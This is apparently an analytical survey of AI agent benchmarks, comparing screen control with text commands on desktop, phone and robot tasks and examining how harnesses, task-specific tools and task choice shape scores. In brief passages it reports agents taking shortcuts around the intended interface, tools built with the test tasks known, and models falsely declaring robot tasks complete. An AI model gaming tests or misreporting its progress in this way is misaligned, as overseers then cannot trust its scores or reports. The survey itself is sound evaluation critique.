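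These models nevertheless did better with the screen, by 25 to 28 points on the official scores. The gap shrinks to between 7 and 10 points on the audited scores, but the screen agents' scores were not audited and might have risen too. The harness changed along with the interface, so experiments that compare the two interfaces under the same conditions give a better estimate of the gap.

### Tools written with the tasks in view

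A developer can also add ready-made functions for the programs in the benchmark. *AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds 122 such functions for 198 OSWorld tasks in seven applications, keeping the original instructions and scoring. An agent can call them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools.

Many of these functions do general things, such as create a sheet or set the contents of a cell. Others do a specific task from the test. `Fill_blank_above` performs the whole spreadsheet task described above in a single call, and `calculate_employee_ages` turns a column of birthdays into ages. An agent only has to notice that the second function's name matches the request, and doesn't need to know how to calculate with dates in a spreadsheet.

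Within 50 steps, the full system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 77.3% of the tasks, while the same model using only the screen completed 62.1%. Of the 47 spreadsheet tasks, the full system completed 42 and the screen-only model completed 31. The functions probably account for much of the improvement, but the system also has its own methods for selecting tools and interpreting their results. A step can also be a single click in one system and a function call that edits a whole column in another. Xu and colleagues note that isolating the contribution of their controller would require a shared model and a shared set of tools.

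The researchers also acknowledge that the main limitation is that the tasks were public while they developed the functions, so the design could have drawn on knowledge of the test. They leave open whether the same functions would help with new kinds of tasks or other applications, and how far the score would fall without the functions that match particular tasks. They label functions by how much each one does, but these labels don't identify the specialized ones. For example, `calculate_employee_ages` is in the middle category, along with general functions such as exporting a file to PDF.

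An agent with access to such a function doesn't always use it, though. The catalogue contains `calculate_annual_asset_changes`, which closely matches a task about yearly changes in a company's assets. In the run the paper describes, the agent instead used two of the general functions to create a new sheet and write the formulas itself. Measuring how much of a score depends on specialized functions requires checking which ones the agent called, or rerunning the test without them.

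Xu and colleagues also tested a version without GUI actions, which scored 59.1%. They conclude that low-level actions are indispensable. This is plausible, since some tasks depend on fine visual details, but that version was limited to 15 steps instead of 50, which could explain part of the drop.

### Scores with and without extra channels

The official results table records whether an agent received the accessibility tree and whether it had a coding channel, meaning a way to run code directly instead of typing it into a window. These are the leading entries, plus the best one that used the tree, from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official workbook from August 7:

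| Agent | Extra channels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Code | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 86.0% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Code | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 83.4% |
| Coasty CUA v1 | Code | 82.8% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Code | 81.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None | 80.7% |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B (2025) | Accessibility tree and code | 47.3% |

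The mid-2025 rows in this copy match the scores XLANG Lab announced at the time. XLANG Lab normally verifies an entry by running the agent itself, though it also accepts records from institutions it trusts. Most entries are single runs, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

Some agents now achieve high scores using only the screen, so the terminal shortcut no longer explains the best results. But "screen-only" describes how an agent can interact with the computer, not what it did there. Epoch AI saw models without a code-execution tool, including Claude Sonnet 4, install Python libraries for editing spreadsheets. Claude Fable 5 could have done the same by typing into a terminal window.

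But even on a pessimistic assumption, shortcuts can account for only part of Fable's score. If Fable used a shortcut to pass every task where Epoch AI found one, those tasks gave it 45 points. The other 41 must have come from the remaining 55% of the tasks, so it solved about three quarters of those. If 72% of the benchmark can be done with typed commands, as the audited Codex score suggests, and Fable passed all of those tasks, it still solved about half of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in July 2025, scored 43.9%, which in principle could have come entirely from tasks with a shortcut.

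A coding channel still seems to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% from screenshots alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, although that framework may add more than code. Among frameworks built on Claude Opus 4.5, those with a coding channel scored between 66.0% and 76.3%, and one without scored 67.1%, so the channel doesn't always help. In August 2025, the best entry with a coding channel led the best one without by about five points, 60.8% to 56.0%. A year later the lead was about four points, and both scores had risen by around 30 points, so most of the progress at the top happened with or without a coding channel.

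### OSWorld 2.0

The original benchmark has little room left to distinguish the best agents, because their scores are already this high and perhaps a tenth of the tasks are broken. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and include jobs such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across an inbox, a bank account and an earlier report. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent can earn partial credit for passing some of them, but must pass them all to complete the task. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit.

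Scores have since risen quickly. In early December, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* board run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, with 44.3% strict completion and 77.7% partial credit. Another run of the same model, also at maximum effort, scored 31.4%. Different releases of the benchmark might explain the gap. According to the *osworld 2* page on the tracking site Steel.dev, the June and August releases have different tasks and grading, and some companies report scores on only a subset.

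The agents in the launch tests received only screenshots, yet terminal commands made up about a quarter of their actions, almost as large a share as clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and calls to other software, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and 37% on the screen. Both models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) provides shell commands directly, so its results belong in a different category from those of the main official baselines, which typically use only GUI actions.

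Other benchmarks could copy how the paper handles shortcuts. For each difficulty built into a task, such as a form that changes while the agent is working, it records whether the agent overcame the difficulty, failed because of it or never faced it. Runs that used a shortcut to avoid the difficulty are counted as never having faced it, even if they earned credit.

On these longer tasks, avoiding the screen can also cause failures. In one task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new instructions kept arriving by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the workbook intact, but missed one approval. The paper attributes most failures to lost constraints, missed updates and unchecked work rather than trouble with basic GUI control or coding.

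## Matched comparisons of screen control and text commands

Unlike the OSWorld results, a matched comparison changes only the interface and keeps the tasks, starting states, scoring and, ideally, the model the same. In 2026, several research groups made such comparisons between screen control and the command-line interface (CLI), where the agent types commands and reads text. Agents often scored lower with the CLI, even though it spares the model from having to find anything on a screen.

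### The 440-task benchmark

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared screen control and text commands on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the design program FreeCAD, LibreOffice and Chrome. Both kinds of agent got the same instructions, starting states and automatic checks of their results. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, because the originals gave steps for using the screen. They also removed tasks that made sense for only one interface.

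The screen agents saw screenshots, used the mouse and keyboard, and were told not to open a terminal. The command agents had to work through CLI-Anything, an open-source project that wraps desktop programs in ready-made commands called skills, such as one that adds a labeled shape to a diagram. They were allowed to read files but not to edit them directly or write scripts to change them. Only the prompts enforced these rules, so an agent could break them.

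An agent passes a task only if the final state passes every check:

| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

The paper's headline comparison is between the best screen agent, at 59.1%, and the best command agent, at 48.2%, but these are different models. Among the three models that used both interfaces, screen control's lead is larger, between 24 and 35 points.

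Zhou and colleagues mostly blame the skill library. They examined 80 failed runs of the best agent on each side and attributed 94% of the command agent's failures to skills that were missing or didn't work as documented. One task required adding four chapter labels to an Audacity project. Every screen agent did this through the menus, but every command agent failed because the available commands didn't reliably save the labels. However, GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same library, so gaps in the library can't fully explain GPT-5.4's low score.

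The screen interface also fills in some defaults that an agent using commands must choose itself. One task asks for a sphere labeled "Planet" in a FreeCAD document. When a user adds a sphere through the menu, FreeCAD automatically gives it the internal name "Sphere". The command agent had to supply that name itself and chose "Planet". It failed because the checks looked for an object named "Sphere", although the instruction never mentioned an internal name. The checks were identical for both interfaces, but in this case they favored screen control.

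Commands had the advantage when a task needed many small, regular steps. One such task was to create a four-page diagram with named pages, labeled shapes and connecting lines. Every command agent passed, creating each element with a command. The screen agents had to place and label every shape on screen, and they ran out of steps before completing most of the diagram.

### Extending the skill library

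Zhou and colleagues then tested how well GPT-5.5 would do if the library had no known gaps. They had GPT-5.5, running in Codex, read the code of the automatic checks and determine whether the existing skills could reliably produce the state each check requires. The skills could do this for 37.6% of the checks. The model then repaired or added skills for the rest and tested them until the library could satisfy every check. People reviewed each phase.

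With the extended library, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks. The results varied greatly between types of work:

| Type of task | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.5, original skills | GPT-5.5, extended skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
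| Computer-aided design | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The increase from 48.2% to 69.3% estimates how many of this agent's failures were due to gaps in the library. The remaining failures, about 31% of tasks, must have other causes, such as choosing the wrong skill or combining skills badly. Web browsing is the clearest case, since the repaired skills did not change its score.

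This last step isn't a fair comparison of the two interfaces, because the model that extended the library could read the scoring code, which specified exactly what the final files had to contain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a diagnostic upper bound, not a score to expect from commands on new tasks. The AnyAct functions have a similar problem, since their developers could also see the tasks. Nobody ran GPT-5.5 on the screen, so the extended library's ten-point lead over GPT-5.4 is also partly a comparison of two models.

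The original comparison was not entirely fair either. The tasks came from a benchmark built for screen agents, so screen control could already produce the required results, while the skill library had gaps that its developers might eventually have filled. The 48.2% score therefore reflects the state of one library in 2026 as much as the capability of typed commands in general. A cleaner experiment would use half of the tasks to repair the library and the other half to test it.

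The researchers also gave the GPT-5.4 screen agent step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks, including the menus to open and the exact names to enter. Its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although the agent finished about a fifth faster. Working out the procedure was apparently not its main difficulty. Even with instructions, it still had to find the right controls and keep track of a long series of actions.

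### Commands without the ban on scripts

The 440 tasks came mostly from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 desktop tasks. Wei and colleagues had run their own comparison on 343 tasks in 14 applications that they considered suitable for commands. Their command agent could use CLI-Anything too, but it could also run shell commands and write Python scripts.

| Agent | Success | Average time per task |
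|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, commands | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

Agents again scored higher with screen control, but Sonnet's gap was only 6 points, or about 20 tasks, compared with 24 points in the 440-task benchmark. The freedom to write scripts probably explains much of why the gap was smaller, but the tasks also differed, and the wording of the original instructions may have helped the screen agents.

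Sonnet also worked more than four times as fast with commands as with screen control. The success rate does not account for speed, but a benchmark with a tight time limit could easily have reversed the ranking of the two interfaces. Some of the delay with screen control depends on the model. GPT-5.4 took less than half as long as Sonnet using the screen, partly because it often combined several mouse and keyboard actions into one step.

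### How the choice of tasks can decide the winner

At first sight, phone agents seem to do much better with text commands than with screen control. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, tested agents that operate Android through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that accepts typed commands. On 45 new types of task, these agents succeeded 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 22% to 33% for agents that used the touchscreen.

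The researchers chose the 45 tasks to show what commands do well. The tasks include deleting every installation file in a folder, finding the three largest categories of expenses, and listing the apps with permission to see the phone's location. An agent using commands can complete many of these tasks with a single command or database query each, while a touchscreen agent may have to scroll through dozens of entries.

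Gu and colleagues also ran the agents on AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark designed for the touchscreen. They wrote command solutions for as many of its 116 tasks as they could and found 13 that commands can't solve, such as copying text from a photo of a receipt or drawing by hand. The same two agents can therefore be compared on four sets of tasks. One is Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which used commands. The other is GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a smaller open model trained to use screens. The figures in the first row follow from those in the next two:

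| Tasks | Claude Code, commands | GUI-Owl, screen |
|---|---|---|
| 13 AndroidWorld tasks that need the screen | 0% | about 51% |
| All 116 AndroidWorld tasks | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| 103 AndroidWorld tasks that commands can solve | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| 45 tasks chosen to favor commands | 68.9% | 33.3% |

The result ranges from a 51-point lead for screen control to a 36-point lead for text commands, depending on the tasks. Small changes in the mix of tasks can change which interface scores higher. If AndroidWorld had included six more tasks like the 13 that need the screen, and each agent had done as well on them as on the 13, both would have scored about 68%.

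Choosing tasks that favor commands is legitimate, since people do want to delete files in bulk and add up their expenses. Gu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks favor screen control because their designers only included tasks that a person could reasonably do by tapping. Zhou and colleagues removed tasks suited to only one interface, which makes their comparison more even but leaves out tasks where the choice of interface matters most.

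None of these phone results isolates the effect of the interface, because the agents also used different models. The command agents mostly ran on leading commercial models, and the touchscreen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. AndroidWorld's leaderboard lists a touchscreen agent at 77.6%, higher than every command agent in the study, though Gu and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score.

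One experiment changed only the interface, by adding four general tools for reading files, writing files, searching for files and querying databases. GPT-5.3 Codex improved by 12 to 14 points on AndroidWorld, depending on the harness, while the scores of three other models, including both Claude models, changed by less than two points. GPT-5.3 Codex improved partly because the tools handle quotation marks and other special characters, which it often got wrong when it wrote raw commands.

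### Adding commands to the screen

Real users don't have to choose between the two interfaces, so it is also worth asking what commands add for an agent that already has the screen. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, tested this on 244 OSWorld tasks, with the same tasks and scoring in both settings:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
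| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 3 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 23.4% | 40.2% | 41 |

Text commands hardly helped the models that had no special training. One likely reason is that the screen-only agents could already type commands into a terminal window. Shi and colleagues also left out operating-system tasks and tasks involving several applications, where commands might have helped more.

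Some models may also have ignored the commands. On a separate set of 160 tasks that offered both interfaces, the untrained Qwen model never used a command and got the lowest score. GPT-5.5 used only commands and got the highest score, even though Shi and colleagues had designed those tasks to require both interfaces.

The last row of the table shows the small Qwen model after Shi and colleagues trained it on 4,923 successful runs in which Kimi K2.5 had used both interfaces. Its screen-only score barely changed, but it solved 41 more tasks with commands than without them. Much of this advantage seems to be specific to the applications used in training, since half of them were the ones in OSWorld. In the word processor LibreOffice Writer, the model scored 35% before training, 39% after training on other applications only, and 52% when the training included the OSWorld applications. A test that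 adds an unfamiliar interface without training the model to use it may therefore underestimate how much that interface could help.

### The gap since 2025

Commands had a much clearer advantage in early 2025, at least for programming. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) gave agents 300 software engineering tasks in the code editor VS Code. The tasks were of 15 kinds, including fixing bugs, recreating a web page from a picture and proving theorems. The agents had only the mouse and keyboard in one version, while in the other they could also call commands to read and edit files and use a shell.

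| Model | Screen only | With file and shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.2% | 8.9% |

Every model did at least four times as well with text commands as with screen control. The screen agents clicked on the wrong icons, typed code into the search bar and got the indentation wrong. All the models except Claude had numbered labels on buttons and text fields to help them use the screen, but they still did worse there than Claude. The limit of 20 steps per task probably added to the gap, because one command can make an edit that takes many clicks and keystrokes.

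For four of the 15 kinds of task, Aggarwal and Welleck also added higher-level functions, such as one that shows a live preview of a web page. Each function ran a fixed sequence of ordinary editor actions, so in principle an agent with only the mouse and keyboard could have done the same:

| Task | Screen only | With file and shell commands | With higher-level functions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench) | 0% | 15% | 19% |
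| Recreating a web page | 23.5% | 48.1% | 79.5% |
| Recreating a chart | 2.7% | 25.3% | 61.6% |
| Writing database queries | 0% | 7% | 17% |

Here, scores rose with each step up in interface level. The agents struggled partly because they didn't use the editor's features. On a task that involved renaming something throughout a program, Claude's score rose from 0% to 50% when it was instructed to use the editor's renaming tool.

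Aggarwal and Welleck revised *Programming with Pixels* in October 2025, and the 2026 conference version reports scores of 22.9% with screen control alone and 50.7% with file and shell commands. The gap in percentage points is about a quarter smaller than in the earlier version, and the commands roughly double the score instead of more than quadrupling it. Some of the benchmark's tasks also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

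In November 2026, the same two researchers found almost no gap. For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), they entered four competitions in which an agent has to find its way through a simulated building or mark objects in a 3D scan or a video. They built a program with a screen interface for each competition, and then compared it with a text API, a set of functions that the model calls by name. The model was the same on both sides of each comparison, a recent version of Google's Gemini Flash:

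| Competition | Task | Text API | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Follow directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| DialNav | Find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| OpenSUN3D | Mark part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, and each competition uses a different measure. The largest gap between the two interfaces is four points, and each interface has the higher score twice.

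Both interfaces, however, gave access to the same powerful tools. In the video task, the agent picks out an object in one frame, and SAM 3, a separate model, traces its outline and follows it through the rest of the video. In the 3D task, one specialized network turns a selected point into a complete shape, and another, trained on data of the same kind, suggests shapes of its own. In DialNav, a language model that is given the destination determines where the agent is and tells it where to go. The agent still has to explore and judge the results, but in the two marking tasks the tools do most of the fine visual work under either interface. The comparison therefore resembles the one in GameWorld, where both sets of commands were at nearly the same level. It is good evidence that a current model can operate a purpose-built program by mouse about as well as by function call, but it can't show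 how the model would do without the tools.

Aggarwal and Welleck also cite *ApprenticeBench*, a 2026 benchmark by NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. They give no figures from it, so the result adds only a little support.

For ordinary software, text commands are not always easier for an agent than screen control. They remove the need to find things on a screen, but the agent loses the menus that show what is possible and the defaults that a program fills in, and it depends on someone having written the right command. The gap also seems to have narrowed for strong models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did more than four times as well with commands as with screen control on the programming tasks of early 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with commands on the OpenComputer tasks of 2026. The change from programming to general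 desktop tasks probably accounts for part of that reversal.

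## Embody: robot control at four levels of abstraction

Even with the lowest-level desktop interface, a click lands exactly at the coordinates the model outputs, and the screen usually stays the same until the next command. A robot arm can miss its target, and a legged robot can fall over while the model is still computing its next command, so the choice of interface can matter even more in robotics.

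Embody is the suite of robot tests used in *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models on robots ranging from a simulated pendulum to a simulated humanoid. Six were Anthropic's, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored highest overall. The other six came from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. Much stronger models have appeared since, and some of the results are already badly out of date.

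### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Embody uses four kinds of interface, though not every robot came with all four:

- Direct control: the model chooses every low-level action itself. It sets motor torques on the legged robots and small hand movements on the robot arm.
- Python controller: the model writes a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The function then runs the robot without the model, at full speed.
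- Pretrained policy: the model steers a separate network that can already move the robot, for example by telling it how fast to walk and turn.
- Reinforcement learning: the model trains a network of its own. It designs the reward, the network and the training schedule, and it has up to four hours on a graphics processor.

Only the pretrained policy comes with movement skills that somebody else developed. With the Python controller and reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the skills itself, so a good result is mostly its own work. Those two interfaces help mainly with timing, because the model can reason before the robot starts to move.

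| Test | Robot | Interfaces | Trials per model and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control problems | Pendulum, hopper, pinball flippers | Direct, Python, reinforcement learning | 35 |
| Standing and balancing | Go2 robot dog (12 joints), G1 humanoid (29 joints) | Direct, Python, reinforcement learning | 35 |
| Navigation | Go2 robot dog | Pretrained walking policy | 100 |
| 40 kitchen tasks | Panda arm (7 joints) | Direct, pretrained policy | 200 |
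| 10 kitchen tasks with visual aids | Panda arm | Direct | 50 |
| 3 new kitchen tasks | Panda arm | Pretrained policy | 36 |

A few models got 50 trials instead of 35 where the researchers wanted tighter estimates. With 35 trials, chance alone can easily move a success rate by eight points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. Every model got the same prompts, and some might have done better with prompts tuned for them.

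### Legged robots without a ready-made controller

The simple control problems included TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game in which the model has to keep a ball in the air. Berman and colleagues invented it because pendulums and hoppers appear often in training data. On TwinFlipper and the pendulum, older and newer models mostly did about equally well on their first attempts. The newer models did better on later attempts, when they could adjust to what had gone wrong. A test that allowed one attempt would have missed most of the progress between model generations, but the best result from several attempts is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a robot that gets only one.

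On the robot dog, the Python controller made a large difference for some models. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote controllers that kept the dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers consider long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers about as good, but did far worse than the best Claude models when they had to set the torques themselves. The Python results suggest that these two models understand how to balance a robot but have difficulty applying that understanding one command at a time. Someone who saw only the direct-control results might wrongly conclude that they lack it.

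These successes were fragile. The simulator reset the robot between attempts, and only a few models ever balanced it robustly on the first try. When the starting positions included some with the dog on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand up.

No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Later Claude models were somewhat better at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

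On the simple control problems, nearly all models did worse with reinforcement learning than with a Python controller, even though engineers often use reinforcement learning to make robots walk. To train a network, a model has to define a good reward, manage long runs and make several design choices that depend on each other. The main exception was GPT-5.4 on TwinFlipper, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent network, despite doing relatively poorly through the other interfaces. For the legged robots, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best networks.

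### A clock that stops for the model

Legged robots need about 83 commands a second, so Embody paused the simulator while a model generated its next command. Without extended reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second. At that rate, the about 166 commands needed for two seconds of balancing would have taken a model 7 to 14 minutes.

With the pause, the test approximates what a model could do if it ran 200 to 400 times faster. Berman and colleagues call this an upper bound and expect models to speed up, which is a reasonable justification for the pause. But the direct-control scores for legged robots are not evidence that any of these models could have kept a real robot dog upright by setting torques.

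Pausing the clock also lets a model think longer without penalty. In Embody, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn at high reasoning settings. Success can depend heavily on that time. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters trained to control a robot arm. It solved 74.4% of a set of simulated tasks at a high reasoning setting and 21.9% at a low one. Even on very fast hardware, a move takes about 4.3 seconds at the high setting and 1.1 seconds at the low one. A benchmark that pauses the environment can report the 74.4% and ignore the delay, which may rule out the high setting when the environment keeps moving.

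The speed limit matters less for the other interfaces. A Python controller or a trained network runs as fast as the robot needs, and the model does not have to write or train one at that speed. An arm on a fixed base can usually hold still while it waits for the model's next command, so the researchers did not pause the simulator for the kitchen tasks.

### Kitchen tasks by hand movements

LIBERO is a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with instructions such as "put the plate on the stove". Embody used 40 tasks adapted from it, with five attempts at each. Under direct control, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never object coordinates. It responded with seven numbers that controlled the gripper's movement.

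Success rates ranged from 0% for several models to 5.5% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 10%.

Partial progress was more common. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 to reach, touch and grasp the right object. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes. Counting grasps would therefore have ranked Opus 4.6 above Mythos Preview.

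Even this kind of direct control relies heavily on software. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) describes a similar interface for LIBERO, in which the model specifies a target position for the hand. An adapter draws a straight line to it and splits the line into about eleven smaller commands on average, and a standard controller works out how to move the joints. The test also ends in success as soon as the objects are in the right place, so a model doesn't have to judge whether it has finished. Models are bad at this judgment: in 287 of 1,800 attempts, a model declared a task complete when it wasn't.

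But an interface can also add difficulties. In the same study, the hand moved on average only 64% to 72% of the commanded distance. If a model planned each move as if the earlier ones had been completed in full, its estimate of the hand's position would soon be wrong.

The low scores from July did not last. These are later results for models that also worked from camera images and gave commands for the position of the hand:

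| Date | Model | LIBERO tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 (Embody) | Claude Mythos Preview | 40 | 5.5% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, best setting | 10 long tasks | 12% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 10 long tasks | 33% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 10 long tasks | 44% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 40 | 49.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 40 | 80.6% |

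Espinola and colleagues produced the October figures, and Tang and colleagues produced the November ones. The three studies used different prompts and limits, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the models improved, but a rise from 5.5% to 80.6% is too large to attribute to prompts alone without strong evidence. Performance on real arms followed a similar trend. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) estimate that models' performance under direct control doubled about every 54 days between July and October, although the models were still too imprecise and inefficient to finish tasks within a practical number of moves.

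Embody's conclusion about extra reasoning has held up especially poorly. Extra reasoning made little difference to most of its results, and Embody considered it unlikely, by itself, to overcome the models' problems with low-level control. Later, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 31 points to its score. The effect still depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5 did worse at high effort than at medium effort in the October tests.

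Before these improvements, Claude models had already scored much higher on similar tasks through interfaces that did more of the work for them. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (January 2026), an unmodified Claude agent with access to privileged state reached 84.9% on LIBERO. In *ASPIRE* (2026), Opus 4.6 reached 55.6% on ten altered LIBERO tasks by writing robot programs and repeatedly debugging them. The same model scored below 5.5% in Embody. Because the tasks differ, the gap between these scores doesn't measure the effect of the interface alone. But the higher scores make it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 failed in Embody because it didn't understand what the tasks required.

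### When a second network proposes the movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In Embody's other kitchen setting, a VLA called MolmoAct, from the research institute Ai2, proposed each movement of the hand. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal.

Every model succeeded far more often than under direct control, and even the older ones completed a meaningful share of the 40 tasks. But they all did substantially worse than MolmoAct did without them, so a program that accepted every MolmoAct proposal would have beaten every language model in the study. The improvement over direct control is therefore not good evidence that a better interface made the models much more capable.

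To find the cause, Berman and colleagues counted how often each model passed along all seven numbers unchanged. On these familiar tasks, the Claude models generally did so more often than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so most often. Mythos Preview was the best at direct control but did worse as a supervisor than those two Opus models because it overrode good proposals too often.

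A supervising model that is right most of the time can still make the system worse, because a long task gives it many chances to ruin the attempt. Suppose a task takes 100 movements and the VLA would succeed if left alone. If the model replaces one in twenty of the VLA's proposals, and one replacement in five ruins the attempt, the chance of success falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice the chance would be higher, since the arm can usually recover from an error.

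A high rate of accepting MolmoAct's proposals could mean that a model has good judgment, or that it accepts everything. To distinguish the two, the researchers wrote three new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. MolmoAct failed all three. The oldest Claude models kept accepting its proposals at about the same rate as before, which suggests that they weren't judging them. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 accepted far fewer, although they often couldn't find a better movement themselves. Several models did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks.

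The choice of tasks partly explains both results. MolmoAct was already good at the familiar tasks, so a supervisor had more room to lower its score than to raise it. MolmoAct scored zero on the new tasks, so a supervisor could only match or improve on it. The evidence that supervision helps is fairly weak, since it comes from three tasks and 36 trials per model.

Later work makes the improvement more believable by confirming that small changes can make VLAs fail almost completely. Tang and colleagues cite results for π0.5, another VLA, which solves 96.9% of the standard LIBERO tasks. When it gets an instruction for a different task in the same scene, its success rate falls to 0.75%, and it tends instead to carry out the task it was trained on. A language model that can read the new instruction can help a lot in such cases.

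The penalty on familiar tasks may also come from requiring a language model to approve every movement. *Harness VLA* (2026) instead lets the language model call a VLA as a primitive within a larger plan. On LIBERO-Pro, a version of the benchmark with changed goals and layouts, this system solved 72.1% of the tasks with GPT-5.5, 82.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 92.6% with GPT-6 Astra. These scores suggest that the way a model shares control with a policy strongly affects performance. However, the VLA setup and tasks differ from Embody's, so the scores don't show that Embody's models would have done well with the same arrangement.

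### Navigation with a ready-made walk

In the navigation tests, a pretrained policy handled walking for the simulated robot dog. The model chose only how fast the dog should move forward, move sideways or turn, and it received occasional images from a forward-facing camera. The eleven tasks included walking to a table marked with a blue X, searching for a red ball behind obstacles, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the markers had disappeared.

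Mythos Preview had the best composite score, 54 out of 100, at its highest reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40 at the settings reported. The models scored this low even though the interface handled all the difficult physics. They could usually manage simple trips but lost track of where they were on longer ones.

To test planning separately from vision, one task gave the model a map of an L-shaped hallway and required it to write all its movement commands in advance, with no camera to help it correct mistakes. Most models struggled at first but improved with practice runs, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed every trial, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues concluded that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan routes in general.

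A test at the level of motor torques would have hidden this weakness, because the robot would have fallen over before it went far enough to get lost.

### Small amounts of exact information

The researchers also changed what the models could see, without changing their commands. For the arm, the most useful addition by far was a cursor, a small red X on the image from the camera at the gripper. The model could move it to any point and ask which object was there and how far away it was. On ten kitchen tasks under direct control, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Every other model also improved a lot.

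The best aid for the robot dog was a compass that gave its heading in degrees. The compass raised the navigation score of every configuration tested.

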